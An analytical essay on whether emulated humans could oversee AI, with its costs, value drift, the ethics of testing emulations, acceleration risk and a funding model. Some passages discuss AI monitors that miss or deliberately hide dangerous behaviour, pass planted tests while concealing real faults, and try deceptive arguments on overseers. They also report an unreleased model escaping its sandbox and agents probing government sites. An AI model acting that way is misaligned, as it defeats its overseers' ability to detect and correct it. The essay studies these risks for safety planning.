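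The ratio matters less for questions of value, such as when a medical AI should follow a patient's wishes over the family's, because one answer could guide millions of later decisions. There is also usually time to ask biological people.

The last task is alignment research. At five times ordinary speed, an emulated researcher would be awake for about 29,000 hours a calendar year, or nearly 15 ordinary working years. This would be most valuable for a problem that one gifted person has to think through from start to finish. If AI models could also do the research, more than a thousand of them could run on as many chips as one emulated researcher uses, and the difficulty would again be checking their results.

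### Reasons to want a human mind

The main attraction of emulated overseers is that they would start with human values. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, replies that humans are not aligned with one another, so uploads would not be aligned with humans or each other. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A world of competing human emulations* argued that some people would be as dangerous as a hostile AI if they had enough power. The plan's defender suggested emulating more than ten people, so that the others could restrain anyone who turned out to be evil. That is sensible, but it requires more than ten destructive scans and over $3.5 billion a year in computing, at about $350 million per emulation.

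Choosing those people would be difficult. The defender proposed selecting the first groups for philosophical competence, but a critic replied that such groups would not represent humanity, because philosophically competent people are much more likely to be atheists. Volunteers for a scan that kills them would be unusual in other ways, perhaps including their attitude to risk.

A second attraction is known expertise. Operators could choose to emulate a judge with thirty years of published rulings, or a security expert with a long record of finding flaws. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. djbinder disagrees, arguing that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have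 put far more effort into designing and testing it. He also doubts that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. A judge's record is good evidence of how they decide cases in court, but weaker evidence of how they would behave as software with authority over powerful AI.

One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* expected experiments to reveal whether an emulation was truly human or only a "humanish" simulation. But even a truly human one might not be a good overseer.

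The public might also accept rulings from a human mind more readily than rulings from an AI. djbinder thinks this adds little, because biological people with AI tools could give the rulings themselves. Copying makes representation harder. Under "one upload, one vote", a principle that *3. Uploading* discusses, anyone who could afford more chips could create more voters. A committee of 100 copies of one person might be unanimous and still represent only that person.

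Copies of an emulated person could check one another's work. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults independently, three reviewers together miss only 0.1 percent. But copies of one person have the same training and blind spots, so three of them might miss nearly the same 10 percent. An argument that deceived one would probably deceive them all. Copies would be good at catching lapses of attention, which vary from one reading to the next, but operators would need different people to catch errors of judgement.

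### Changes in personality and values

An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might still talk sensibly. djbinder compares the likely result to long-term drug use, after which a person is recognisable but learns and handles emotions differently. As evidence that small chemical changes affect real people, he cites SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, which alter how people process emotions, and a change to a single building block of the enzyme COMT, which measurably affects how people think. He considers it quite possible that uploading would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

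Many people who take antidepressants do responsible jobs well, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. Testers would also notice if an emulated person were insane, but they would find it much harder to notice if one had become slightly more trusting or slightly less worried about risk.

Testers could compare the emulation only with records made before the scan. Suppose the donor had judged 300 difficult cases and would have changed their mind on 10 percent of them if asked again. An emulation that disagreed with the donor's answers on 12 percent would probably pass the test, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the error would be serious if the extra 2 percent were all decisions to let an AI system do something dangerous.

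Values can also change in an accurate emulation. One participant in the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations* said that their own values had changed in ten years, and expected a faster copy to diverge from them quickly. At five times ordinary speed, ten years of experience take two calendar years. The post's defender replied that people usually endorse how their values change. The critic was sceptical, because people judge the change by their current values. If the emulation is an overseer, the public might also not endorse the person it has become, having given authority to the earlier one.

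Isolation could make such changes worse. For an emulated person running at five times ordinary speed, an hour's conversation with a biological friend would take five hours, most of it spent waiting. Other emulated people could keep them company at the same speed, but each would cost another $40,000 an hour.

Operators could limit drift by returning the overseer to a saved state. Salamon describes saving a copy of someone when they are most productive and rebooting from it later, and jokes that Big Brother could use this to keep people's goals fixed. But an overseer who was reset often would have the same handicap as one with fixed synapses. An AI system could keep trying new deceptive arguments on them, and they would not remember the earlier attempts.

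Deliberate changes are riskier than drift. Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them, and competition would encourage this. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* asked whether an organisation that used only ordinary uploads could beat one that gave its minds a working memory of a million items. The defender's answers included regulating the second organisation out of existence. Regulation might work while few organisations could run an emulation, but it would become harder as computing got cheaper.

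### Who would control the overseers?

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that a single uploaded brain could become a vast population of extremely fast thinkers. Salamon warns that a clan of copies could take over by economic means or by hacking. The first emulated people would need too much computing for this to happen quickly, since one percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 of them. But an overseer's power would come mainly from the authority to approve what AI systems do, and a small group could abuse that authority.

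Copies might also be more loyal to one another than to anyone else. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examines evolutionary pressures that favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman argues that such groups could be more likely to override human values, because they would be capable and well coordinated, but could also help to solve global coordination problems. Their members would be poor checks on one another, since they would have little reason to report each other.

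A more immediate danger is that the person who controls the hardware could keep asking copies of an overseer until one approved a dangerous request. Suppose each copy had a 1 percent chance of approving, depending on its mood and how the operator presented the request. An operator who secretly asked 100 copies would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approval, and could then delete the copies that refused and present the approval as the decision of a trusted person. To prevent this, several independent institutions would have to control the hardware jointly and keep a record of every copy that ran.

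### Using untrustworthy emulations to build better ones

*Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman, 2012) starts from the possibility that the first productive emulations will be unstable or inhuman, perhaps resembling brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had gradually altered to improve their performance. A company or state that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous competitive advantage, so a long wait would make it more likely that somebody deployed the bad ones.

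Shulman's proposal is to shorten the wait by putting the untrustworthy emulations to work:

1. Developers create emulations that are intelligent enough for research but that nobody trusts.
2. The emulations work on improving brain emulation, while biological people supervise them to prevent escape or sabotage.
3. Developers use the results to make accurate emulations of people they have selected for stability, loyalty and ethics.

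On hardware a hundred times faster, trustworthy emulations could do a development team's work about a hundred times faster, but supervision would slow untrusted ones. If they had to wait for biological supervisors for 5 percent of the time an ordinary team would take, Amdahl's law implies that they would be about 17 times faster than that team. This supports Shulman's view that the gains could still be large. At djbinder's limit of five times human speed, however, they would be only about four times faster, and laboratory work would reduce the gain further.

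The plan also requires people to supervise minds they don't trust, which is the problem emulated overseers are supposed to solve. This isn't necessarily circular, because supervising one research project in a sealed facility is easier than supervising AI throughout the economy, and supervisors could test the project's results on animals. But AI models could do the same research under the same supervision. If powerful AI labour arrives before any productive emulation, as djbinder expects, developers will have little reason to use damaged human minds for the research.

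### Cheaper ways to keep people in charge

The $350 million that it costs to run one emulated person for a year would pay about 875 biological experts to work full time at $200 an hour. The emulated person could do the work of at most 15 experts, so the biological experts would do nearly 60 times as much. Reviewing the 300 samples described earlier would cost $30,000 with biological experts and between $1.2 million and $6 million with an emulated person. djbinder estimates that an AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, about a millionth of the cost of having an emulated person write one.

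The most practical alternative combines biological people and AI. If AI monitors read all the output of 1,250 AI copies and flagged one word in every 10,000 for human attention, one biological person could read the resulting 250 words a minute. Four or five people working in shifts could cover the whole week for less than $2 million a year. However, the monitors might miss dangerous behaviour or deliberately hide it. People can test them by planting known faults and counting how many they find, although a monitor that recognised the tests could pass them and still hide real faults. Emulated people would face the same problem, because they too could read only a tiny share of the output and would depend on AI monitors to choose it.

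Supporters of emulation can answer that oversight is worth paying for. One emulated person would cost less than half a percent of what the world spends each year on AI research and development, and nobody can hire 875 copies of the best available expert. Emulation could also become much cheaper if engineers managed to distil an emulated person into a smaller model. These points are fair, but they justify emulation only if emulated overseers would be better than a few hundred very good biological experts.

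Speed is a better answer, because hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster. Salamon imagines a country that is four years ahead of its rivals and runs emulations a thousand times faster than biological people, which gives it 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. At five times human speed, the same lead would give 20 years. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* argues that humans can keep control only if they speed themselves up about as much as AI does, and imagines an AI civilisation living through a million years within one to four calendar years. Someone thinking at five times human speed would live through only 5 to 20 years in that time. At that speed, the first emulated people would be fast enough to help in an emergency lasting hours, but far too slow to keep up with AI of that kind.

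People also disagree about whether humans should keep making the decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, and that the systems' values should change as they reflect. On this view, emulated overseers would be of little use, except perhaps while the AI systems are being tested. The philosopher Bradford Saad used to think that emulation might help with alignment but is now pessimistic, partly because it seems very unlikely to arrive soon enough.

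### What operators would owe an overseer

djbinder's comparison leaves out moral status, which could make emulated overseers more expensive or rule them out. It is unclear whether they would be conscious. Scientific American notes that some theories attribute consciousness to interactions between parts of the brain, which an emulation might reproduce, but that the science is far from settled.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that makes an emulation called Emma safe through secret tests, confinement and changes to her mind. They identify ten ways in which this would probably wrong her. Several of the same measures would be useful for keeping an overseer trustworthy:

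| Measure | Why operators would want it | Wrong that Bradley and Saad identify |
|---|---|---|
| Delete copies that fail tests | To keep bad overseers out of the job | Destruction |
| Stage false emergencies | To see how the overseer behaves under pressure | Deception |
| Record the overseer's thoughts | To detect corruption or collusion | Surveillance |
| Edit unwanted beliefs or goals | To correct drift | Brainwashing |
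| Block access to outside networks | To prevent escape or a takeover | Confinement |
| Prevent self-improvement | To limit the overseer's power | Stunting |
| Require work without fair pay | To keep costs down | Exploitation |

Consent would make some of these measures more acceptable. Emma is a composite of thousands of brains, so nobody could ask for her consent before creating her. A single donor could agree in advance to being scanned, copied and tested, including with false emergencies. Each copy would remember agreeing, but might feel differently once it had to do the work. Bradley and Saad point out that consent at one time doesn't guarantee consent later, especially if the person's mind has changed. They also argue that consent needs stronger evidence when the treatment mainly benefits others, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. Consent to a fatal scan to supervise AI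 would need even stronger evidence.

The problem remains even if we doubt that emulated people are conscious. Bradley and Saad consider it reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They consider it unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests are at least comparable to a human's. If deleting a person with such interests is as bad as killing a human, then even at 1 percent, deleting 1,000 copies during testing would be as bad, on average, as killing ten people.

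A government might reply that an AI catastrophe would be far worse. Bradley and Saad don't reject this argument in principle, but note that people have often used the greater good to excuse atrocities against outsiders. The argument is also weak if biological people could provide similar oversight without anyone being scanned or deleted.

Pausing an overseer is easier to defend than resetting or deleting one, because operators could restart that person later. Saving the 3.5 petabytes that describe an emulated person would cost about $40,000 at 2023 disk prices. A reset erases everything since the last save, which could be months of someone's life. Letting an overseer retire would be kinder than pausing or resetting them, but would cost as much as keeping them at work.

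Ordinary working hours would be expensive too. If an overseer worked 40 hours a week at human speed but ran for all 168, each hour of work would cost $168,000 instead of $40,000. Operators could avoid the extra cost by pausing the overseer after every shift, but the overseer would then experience only work.

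## Could the research itself make AI more dangerous?

The research could make AI more dangerous, but nobody knows by how much. An emulation needs rules for how a brain learns, and AI developers could use some of those rules long before anyone had a working emulation. In a 2026 memo, djbinder estimated that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That is plausible for a modest grant made while AI companies are advancing quickly anyway. A programme costing tens of billions of dollars could have a much larger effect, especially during an AI moratorium.

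### The argument against starting

The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, written in 2026, accepts that a true emulation would be very valuable. Its author thinks that superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity, and that an emulated person might be able to prevent this. The objection is to what researchers would produce on the way:

1. Nobody can get to an emulation in one leap. Some brain regions, cell types and processes are much harder to scan and model than others, so researchers will solve the problem in pieces over many years.
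2. Some of the pieces will be powerful. An emulated person is useful because human brains learn and reason well, so a project that is close to finishing must already have much of that ability running on a computer.
3. AI developers will take the useful pieces and combine them with their own methods. They don't need the result to be human, only to work.
4. A project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish.

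On this view, solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem does harm, and only complete success does good. The harm comes before any success, so it happens whether or not the research is finished. If a finished emulation did ten times as much good as the partial results did harm, the research would be worth doing only if it had more than a 10 percent chance of being finished.

The essay calls the pieces partial brain emulations. They don't need to think or speak, and an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. In the comments, the author gives the example of a harmless mouse emulation built as a test. Somebody else could copy its simulated cortex many times and train the enlarged network the way developers train AI now, and that network might be dangerous.

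The essay also considers several ways to avoid the problem. A secret project would have to prevent leaks from a very large staff for many years. A project that copied brains without trying to understand them would still develop tools that could copy a piece of cortex. Leaving out long-term learning would be safer, but the author thinks the result would be only about as useful as a language model. That may be too pessimistic, since an overseer with fixed synapses could still make short, self-contained judgements.

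Modellers could also use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), one group proposed recording a mouse's whole life on video and audio, training an artificial network to match it, and checking the network against a scan of the mouse's brain. They put the cost at around $10 million. The essay objects to such methods because training a network to be capable is much easier than making it work the way a brain does. The product would be less human, and AI developers could copy the technique.

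The Foresight Institute reports no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would make AI more capable without making it safer. In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good. It cites Bostrom's argument that AI loosely inspired by the brain is less safe than other kinds. It also notes that people might have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to more capable AI.

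### Would AI developers need the help?

One commenter on the essay replied that AI companies are already making their systems more capable without help from brain research. The commenter also doubted that a brain scan would reveal how intelligence works. Researchers can read every number inside a language model and still don't have a theory of how it thinks, so a complete record of a brain might be just as hard to interpret.

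The author answered that the plan for emulation assumes the opposite. If an emulated person could do something important that AI could not, then the research must have put a new ability into a computer, and AI developers could take it. This is a good answer to people who want to enhance an emulated person into a superintelligence. It works less well against human-speed oversight, which needs an overseer people can trust. An emulated person could be worse than AI at every task and still be a useful check on it, and their brain might then contain little that AI developers still wanted.

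### The case for mapping connections

A second commenter agreed that a project aimed at human emulation would probably do harm, but was enthusiastic about some kinds of connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the reasons in full.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, among other things, produce innate drives such as hunger and, Byrnes thinks, the instincts behind compassion. Understanding the learning algorithms could help people build powerful AI, whereas understanding the circuits behind human drives could help them give AI good motives. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex as long afterwards as possible. Nearly all the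 neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning parts.

A connectome would help much more with the drives than with the learning. In the cortex, it mostly records what an animal has learned and gives only indirect evidence of how. Biologists have also published so many papers on cortical structure that another map would add little. But researchers have closely studied few of the hundreds of specialised circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second commenter estimated that there are a few thousand distinct groups of neurons to understand, and that laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

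In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for mapping whole mammalian brains. They point out that the existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers now train AI partly on whether people approve of its answers, which shapes its outward behaviour but may not change its internal drives. Marblestone and Payne hope that brain circuits will suggest better rewards for training.

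This is a reasonable case for mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem, although nobody has yet shown that such a map can make an AI system safer. It is a much weaker case for emulation, because Byrnes expects that anyone trying to emulate a brain would first learn enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody would then build it. Having a human connectome ready in advance might allow emulation to arrive at about the same time as brain-like AI. With very good secrecy and some luck, emulations might then arrive a few years earlier. In 2023 Byrnes also hoped for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s, which now looks too early, since nobody has finished even a mouse connectome.

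The essay expresses a little sympathy for connectomics but doubt that it would help much with alignment. A whole-brain map would include the cortex, and publishing it would probably make partial emulations easier to build.

### The estimate of one day

In an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by $100 million as a fraction of annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The appendix puts that spending at $1 billion to $2 billion.

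| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Days by which AI arrives earlier | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The appendix labels the last row as days per year until advanced AI arrives, but the figures are totals. If AI is ten years away instead of one, neuroscience has ten times as long to contribute, but the $100 million is a tenth as large a share of what the field spends in that time, so the total stays the same.

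The estimate of neuroscience's share of AI progress is less reliable than the estimate of spending. Spending can be measured, and raising the estimate from $1 billion to $4 billion lowers the central result only from 1.1 days to 0.3. The share of progress is a judgement about history, and the future may be different. djbinder puts the average at 3 percent and the most likely value at zero.

The memo also includes the possibility of a sudden breakthrough, with a 20 percent chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery that speeds AI up by five years. The average speedup is then one year per decade, or 10 percent, which is the table's high figure. With the central spending share, $100 million would bring AI forward by 2.6 days on average. In this scenario, that means about a 1 in 700 chance of AI arriving five years sooner, and otherwise no effect. People who worry about emulation research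 mostly worry about the rare case.

The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. The critics argue that it would help more, because emulation requires researchers to get the brain's learning rules working on a computer. If it were ten times as helpful, the central estimate would be eight days.

Finally, $100 million is far too little to emulate anyone. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion programme would bring advanced AI forward by about seven and a half months. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the money would buy microscopes and labour, not ideas. If a tenth of the money produced knowledge that AI developers could use, the figure would be about three weeks. A rapid programme would also begin after powerful AI labour had arrived, so it could speed up only the development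 of still more capable AI.

### What AI has taken from the brain

To estimate how much neuroscience has contributed to AI, djbinder sorts 20 important AI methods by the strength of their link to it. Two have a strong link: the idea of a neural network, dated to 1958, and convolutional networks (1989), which look for the same small patterns all over an image. Five have a weak link, including attention, which lets a model weigh some parts of its input more than others. The other 13 have none. They include backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each connection in a network should change, and the transformer, the design behind most language models.

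Neuroscience's influence on AI has faded. Of the 13 methods on the list from 2011 or later, two have a weak connection to neuroscience and none has a strong one. The seven from 2015 onwards have no connection. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience. For example, a method called temporal-difference learning came from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found signs of it in dopamine neurons nearly a decade later.

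A count like this treats every method as equally important. Neural networks are one item out of 20, but nearly everything else on the list depends on them. Someone who asked in 1957 how much neuroscience had contributed to AI would have missed the largest contribution. The record is good evidence that ordinary neuroscience rarely helps AI, but weaker evidence about a project that succeeded in making a simulated brain learn, which none has done.

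Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite view. They argue that general AI has a vast number of possible designs, of which probably few work, so researchers should study the brain, the only working example known. This argument has weakened as AI has advanced rapidly by other means.

Brain research could still matter where AI remains weak. Leading models did badly at inventing a new training method in Epoch AI's test, and the second commenter considered this ability the dangerous one. Language models already apply existing knowledge very well, so it would be most useful to learn from a brain how people work out something new. Energy use is another weakness. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company developing brain-inspired models that need less power. The company says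 that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information.

Flourish's funding is five times the grant in djbinder's estimate, and the company intends its research to improve AI, which makes a small emulation grant look less important. The essay's author concedes that an emulation project could add little further danger if such a company had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms. But companies like Flourish would be the quickest to use whatever an emulation project published.

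### During a moratorium

A moratorium would make the problem worse, because brain research could continue while other routes to more capable AI were closed. If djbinder's figure of 3 percent for neuroscience's share of AI progress is right, a moratorium that stopped 90 percent of the rest would slow AI progress to about an eighth of its former pace. Neuroscience would then supply nearly a quarter of the remaining progress. The same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by six days instead of less than one. A $30 billion programme would bring it forward by five years if all the money were equally useful to AI, or six months if only a tenth were.

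These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the research would be most dangerous during a moratorium. According to the memo, that is also the only situation in which emulation would have a good chance of being useful. The first commenter thought funding emulation would be the safest thing to do once governments had banned research on advanced AI. The essay's author replied that emulation research is itself research on advanced AI.

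A moratorium would probably restrict large clusters of AI chips, and running an emulated person would require an exemption for about 20,000 chips. This exemption would be another loophole, because the same chips could train or run AI. Inspectors would have to check what the programme was running as well as how much hardware it owned.

Ideas are harder to inspect than hardware. The second commenter doubted that any government could police people who test small models and publish the results, and noted that American export controls on an algorithm had failed. The author thought that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could still delay such work considerably. The two also disagreed about how much benefit would justify speeding up AI. The author would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 percent chance of solving alignment. The commenter thought that speeding up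 AI should weigh heavily against research, but that a large enough benefit could justify it.

### What to fund and what to publish

| Kind of work | The essay's author | Byrnes and the second commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Might be safe, but unlikely to help much | Among the best things to fund |
| A connectome of the whole brain | Publishing it probably helps AI developers | Worth the small risk |
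| How the cortex learns | Dangerous | Leave it as late as possible |
| Designing better rewards for AI | Probably safe, but unlikely to solve alignment | Safe and neglected |
| Neuroscience for enhancing human intelligence | Very good | Would speed up both safety research and AI |

Both sides agree that the most dangerous work is finding out how synapses in the cortex change as a person learns, and an emulated overseer depends on that work. The memo calls a serious programme on these rules the most valuable investment to make before human-level AI arrives, but also the least likely to succeed. A funder who accepted the critics' argument would therefore have to leave out the research that emulation most needs.

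Suggestions about publication are still general. The second commenter proposes asking whether a finding is necessary for building advanced AI. If it is, somebody will probably discover it anyway, and publishing it only makes it available sooner. If it is useful only for making AI safe, as the commenter believes of most work on reward design, it may never appear unless someone deliberately studies it. The essay's author would be stricter, because researchers have often claimed that their work helped safety more than it sped up AI, and funders have been bad at telling when this was true.

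A funder could apply the commenter's test by publishing maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem while restricting access to data on how the cortex learns. The restriction would depart from the field's usual practice of sharing its maps. It would also make the emulation harder to check, because outside scientists need to see the learning rules to judge whether an emulated person is faithful to the original. The programme would therefore have to give some of them access under the same secrecy rules as its own staff.

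## How should a funder decide whether to pay for it?

A funder has two decisions. One is whether to spend up to about $100 million now on research that a later programme could build on. The other is whether governments should spend tens of billions of dollars once powerful AI labour exists. Small grants to test whether emulation can work at all are reasonable, provided the research gives AI developers little they can use. The large programme makes sense only under a moratorium that is likely to last about three years or longer, and none exists as of late 2026.

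### Why both decisions depend on a slowdown

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. AI meets this standard if a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Even with such help, the first emulated person would take roughly 20 to 40 months after that, so it would arrive between late 2028 and early 2031. By then AI would have had years to improve itself, and emulated overseers who think at most five times faster than biological people could not keep up with it.

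A moratorium could pause AI development while emulation caught up, but it would have to start at the right time. If it started before powerful AI could help with the research, people would have to do most of the work themselves, and the first human emulation would probably not arrive before the late 2040s. If it started too late, the AI that needed overseeing might already be beyond human control. Emulation would therefore have its best chance under a moratorium that let researchers keep using powerful AI but stopped anyone from training anything more capable. The value of a grant made now also depends on this timing, because its results are useful for oversight only if somebody finishes the work in time.

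### How long real pauses have lasted

AI companies have begun to pause training, but only for weeks and only in part. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain it. Liu (2026) reported in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (in Chinese) that the company stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and then resumed some of it, but the largest planned run was still on hold. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes another pause, the company's second in three months.

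Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if necessary. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.) Anthropic said that it was delaying to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision, according to the announcement as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

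The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Other measures would gain more time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests capping the share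 of computing that companies use to make AI more capable, and estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its forecasting model, so they don't confirm one another.

None of these measures would provide the minimum of 20 months that emulation needs. A more ambitious plan from the same group would, because it aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", even while arguing that companies should slow down. Lifland wants a pause and then an international agreement, because the United States is not far enough ahead of China to slow down for years on its own. Recent events make a slowdown easier to imagine than it was a year ago, but no company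 has yet stopped all its work on more capable AI.

### The value of arriving sooner

The 2026 memo includes a simple model of what a grant is worth. It assumes that a moratorium, once it begins, has the same chance *h* of collapsing every month. The chance that it is still in force after *t* months is then e^(−*ht*), and it lasts 1/*h* months on average. If emulation takes *T* months, emulated people arrive in time with probability e^(−*hT*). A grant that makes them arrive Δ months sooner raises this probability by

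e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)) − e^(−*hT*)

which is the chance that the moratorium would have collapsed during the months saved.

When Δ is small, the gain is about *h*Δe^(−*hT*). The grant makes little difference if the moratorium is very fragile, because it collapses before emulation is ready either way, or if it is very durable, because it lasts long enough either way. The derivative of the gain with respect to *h* is Δe^(−*hT*)(1 − *hT*), which is zero when *h* = 1/*T*. The gain is therefore largest, at Δ/(e*T*), when the moratorium's average length equals the time that emulation takes.

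### A grant of $100 million now

According to the memo, a grant made now would probably save very little time later, because powerful AI would quickly redo or overtake most of today's research. If such AI is ten years away, the memo's guess is that all the field's work before then would save two months. A $100 million grant would be about 15 percent of the field's spending over those years, so its share of the saving is 0.3 months. If such AI is only three years away, the grant would be half of all spending, but the whole field would save only half a month, so the grant's share is 0.25 months.

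With Δ = 0.3 and *T* = 12, the largest possible gain is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percent. The memo uses 0.3 percent because a moratorium is unlikely to have the ideal length. Under the formula, a gain of 0.3 percent corresponds to an average moratorium of less than four months or more than seven years. For an average of three years, the gain would be 0.6 percent, so the memo's figure may be too low by a factor of two or three.

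The memo then multiplies by three more guesses:

- a 10 percent chance that emulated people would be useful in principle
- a 10 percent chance of a moratorium if they would be
- a reduction in the risk of catastrophe of 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points, if they arrive before the moratorium collapses

The first two make 1 percent, and 0.3% × 1% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points, or about three chances in a million. That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Smaller grants achieve more per dollar because so few people work in the field. The memo estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, worth 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, while $1 billion would save 0.5 months, worth 0.05 basis points per billion. It concludes that spending $10 million might be worthwhile but spending $1 billion would not.

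An estimate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars looks poor only when compared with other work on AI risk, where funders hope to do much better. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the estimate implies an average cost of about $4,000 for each life saved. American regulators often accept costs of more than $10 million to prevent one death. A funder who trusted the estimate would have a good case for paying, so it matters a great deal whether the work would lower the risk, as estimated, or raise it.

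### A programme of $100 billion later

The same formula can be applied to the larger decision. The inputs here are an illustration, and nobody has forecast them. Suppose a $100 billion programme cuts *T* from 60 months to 24, and a moratorium lasts 36 months on average, so that *h* = 1/36. The chance of arriving in time is

- e^(−60/36) = 19 percent without the programme
- e^(−24/36) = 51 percent with it

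The gain is 32 percentage points. With the memo's other inputs, the programme lowers the risk by 0.32 × 1% × 1,000 = 3.2 basis points, or about 0.03 basis points per billion dollars. If a moratorium is already in place when the government decides, the 10 percent chance of one becomes a certainty, and the reduction rises to about 0.3 basis points per billion. The programme would then be worth about as much per dollar as the memo's $100 million grant is now.

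The table changes one input at a time. Each result is in basis points per billion dollars, and the starting point is 0.032.

| Input | Starting value | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a moratorium | 10% | 1%: 0.003 | Certain: 0.32 |
| Chance that emulated people are useful | 10% | 1%: 0.003 | 50%: 0.16 |
| Risk reduction if they arrive in time | 1,000 basis points | 100: 0.003 | 2,000: 0.065 |
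| Chance that emulation works at all | 100% | 40%: 0.013 | – |
| Average length of the moratorium | 36 months | 6 months: 0.002 | 39 months: 0.033 |
| Time needed with the programme | 24 months | 40 months: 0.014 | 20 months: 0.038 |
| Cost | $100 billion | $143 billion: 0.023 | $30 billion: 0.11 |

Microscope costs and research speed change the answer by a factor of five at most. The chance of a moratorium can change it a hundredfold, and so could the chance that emulated people are useful, if estimates of that chance ranged from 1 to 100 percent. Evidence about politics and about how emulated people behave would therefore help a government more than better engineering estimates would.

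The moratorium's length affects the programme's value most when the moratorium is short. If it lasts six months on average, the programme is nearly worthless. Above about 39 months, extra length slowly reduces the programme's value, because slower research would also have time to succeed. The starting value for the average length is therefore close to the most favourable one for the programme.

### What the model leaves out

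The memo's probabilities are invented, as any probabilities for such events would have to be. They also obscure a disagreement about what "useful in principle" means. Someone who thinks a few hundred biological experts with AI tools could do the oversight would put the probability of usefulness far below 10 percent, while someone who expects emergencies too fast for any biological person to handle might put it much higher.

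The model also leaves out technical failure, since it assumes that emulation always works after *T* months. The 40 percent in the table is the median answer from the survey of neuroscientists, and it is too high here because the question covered only old memories.

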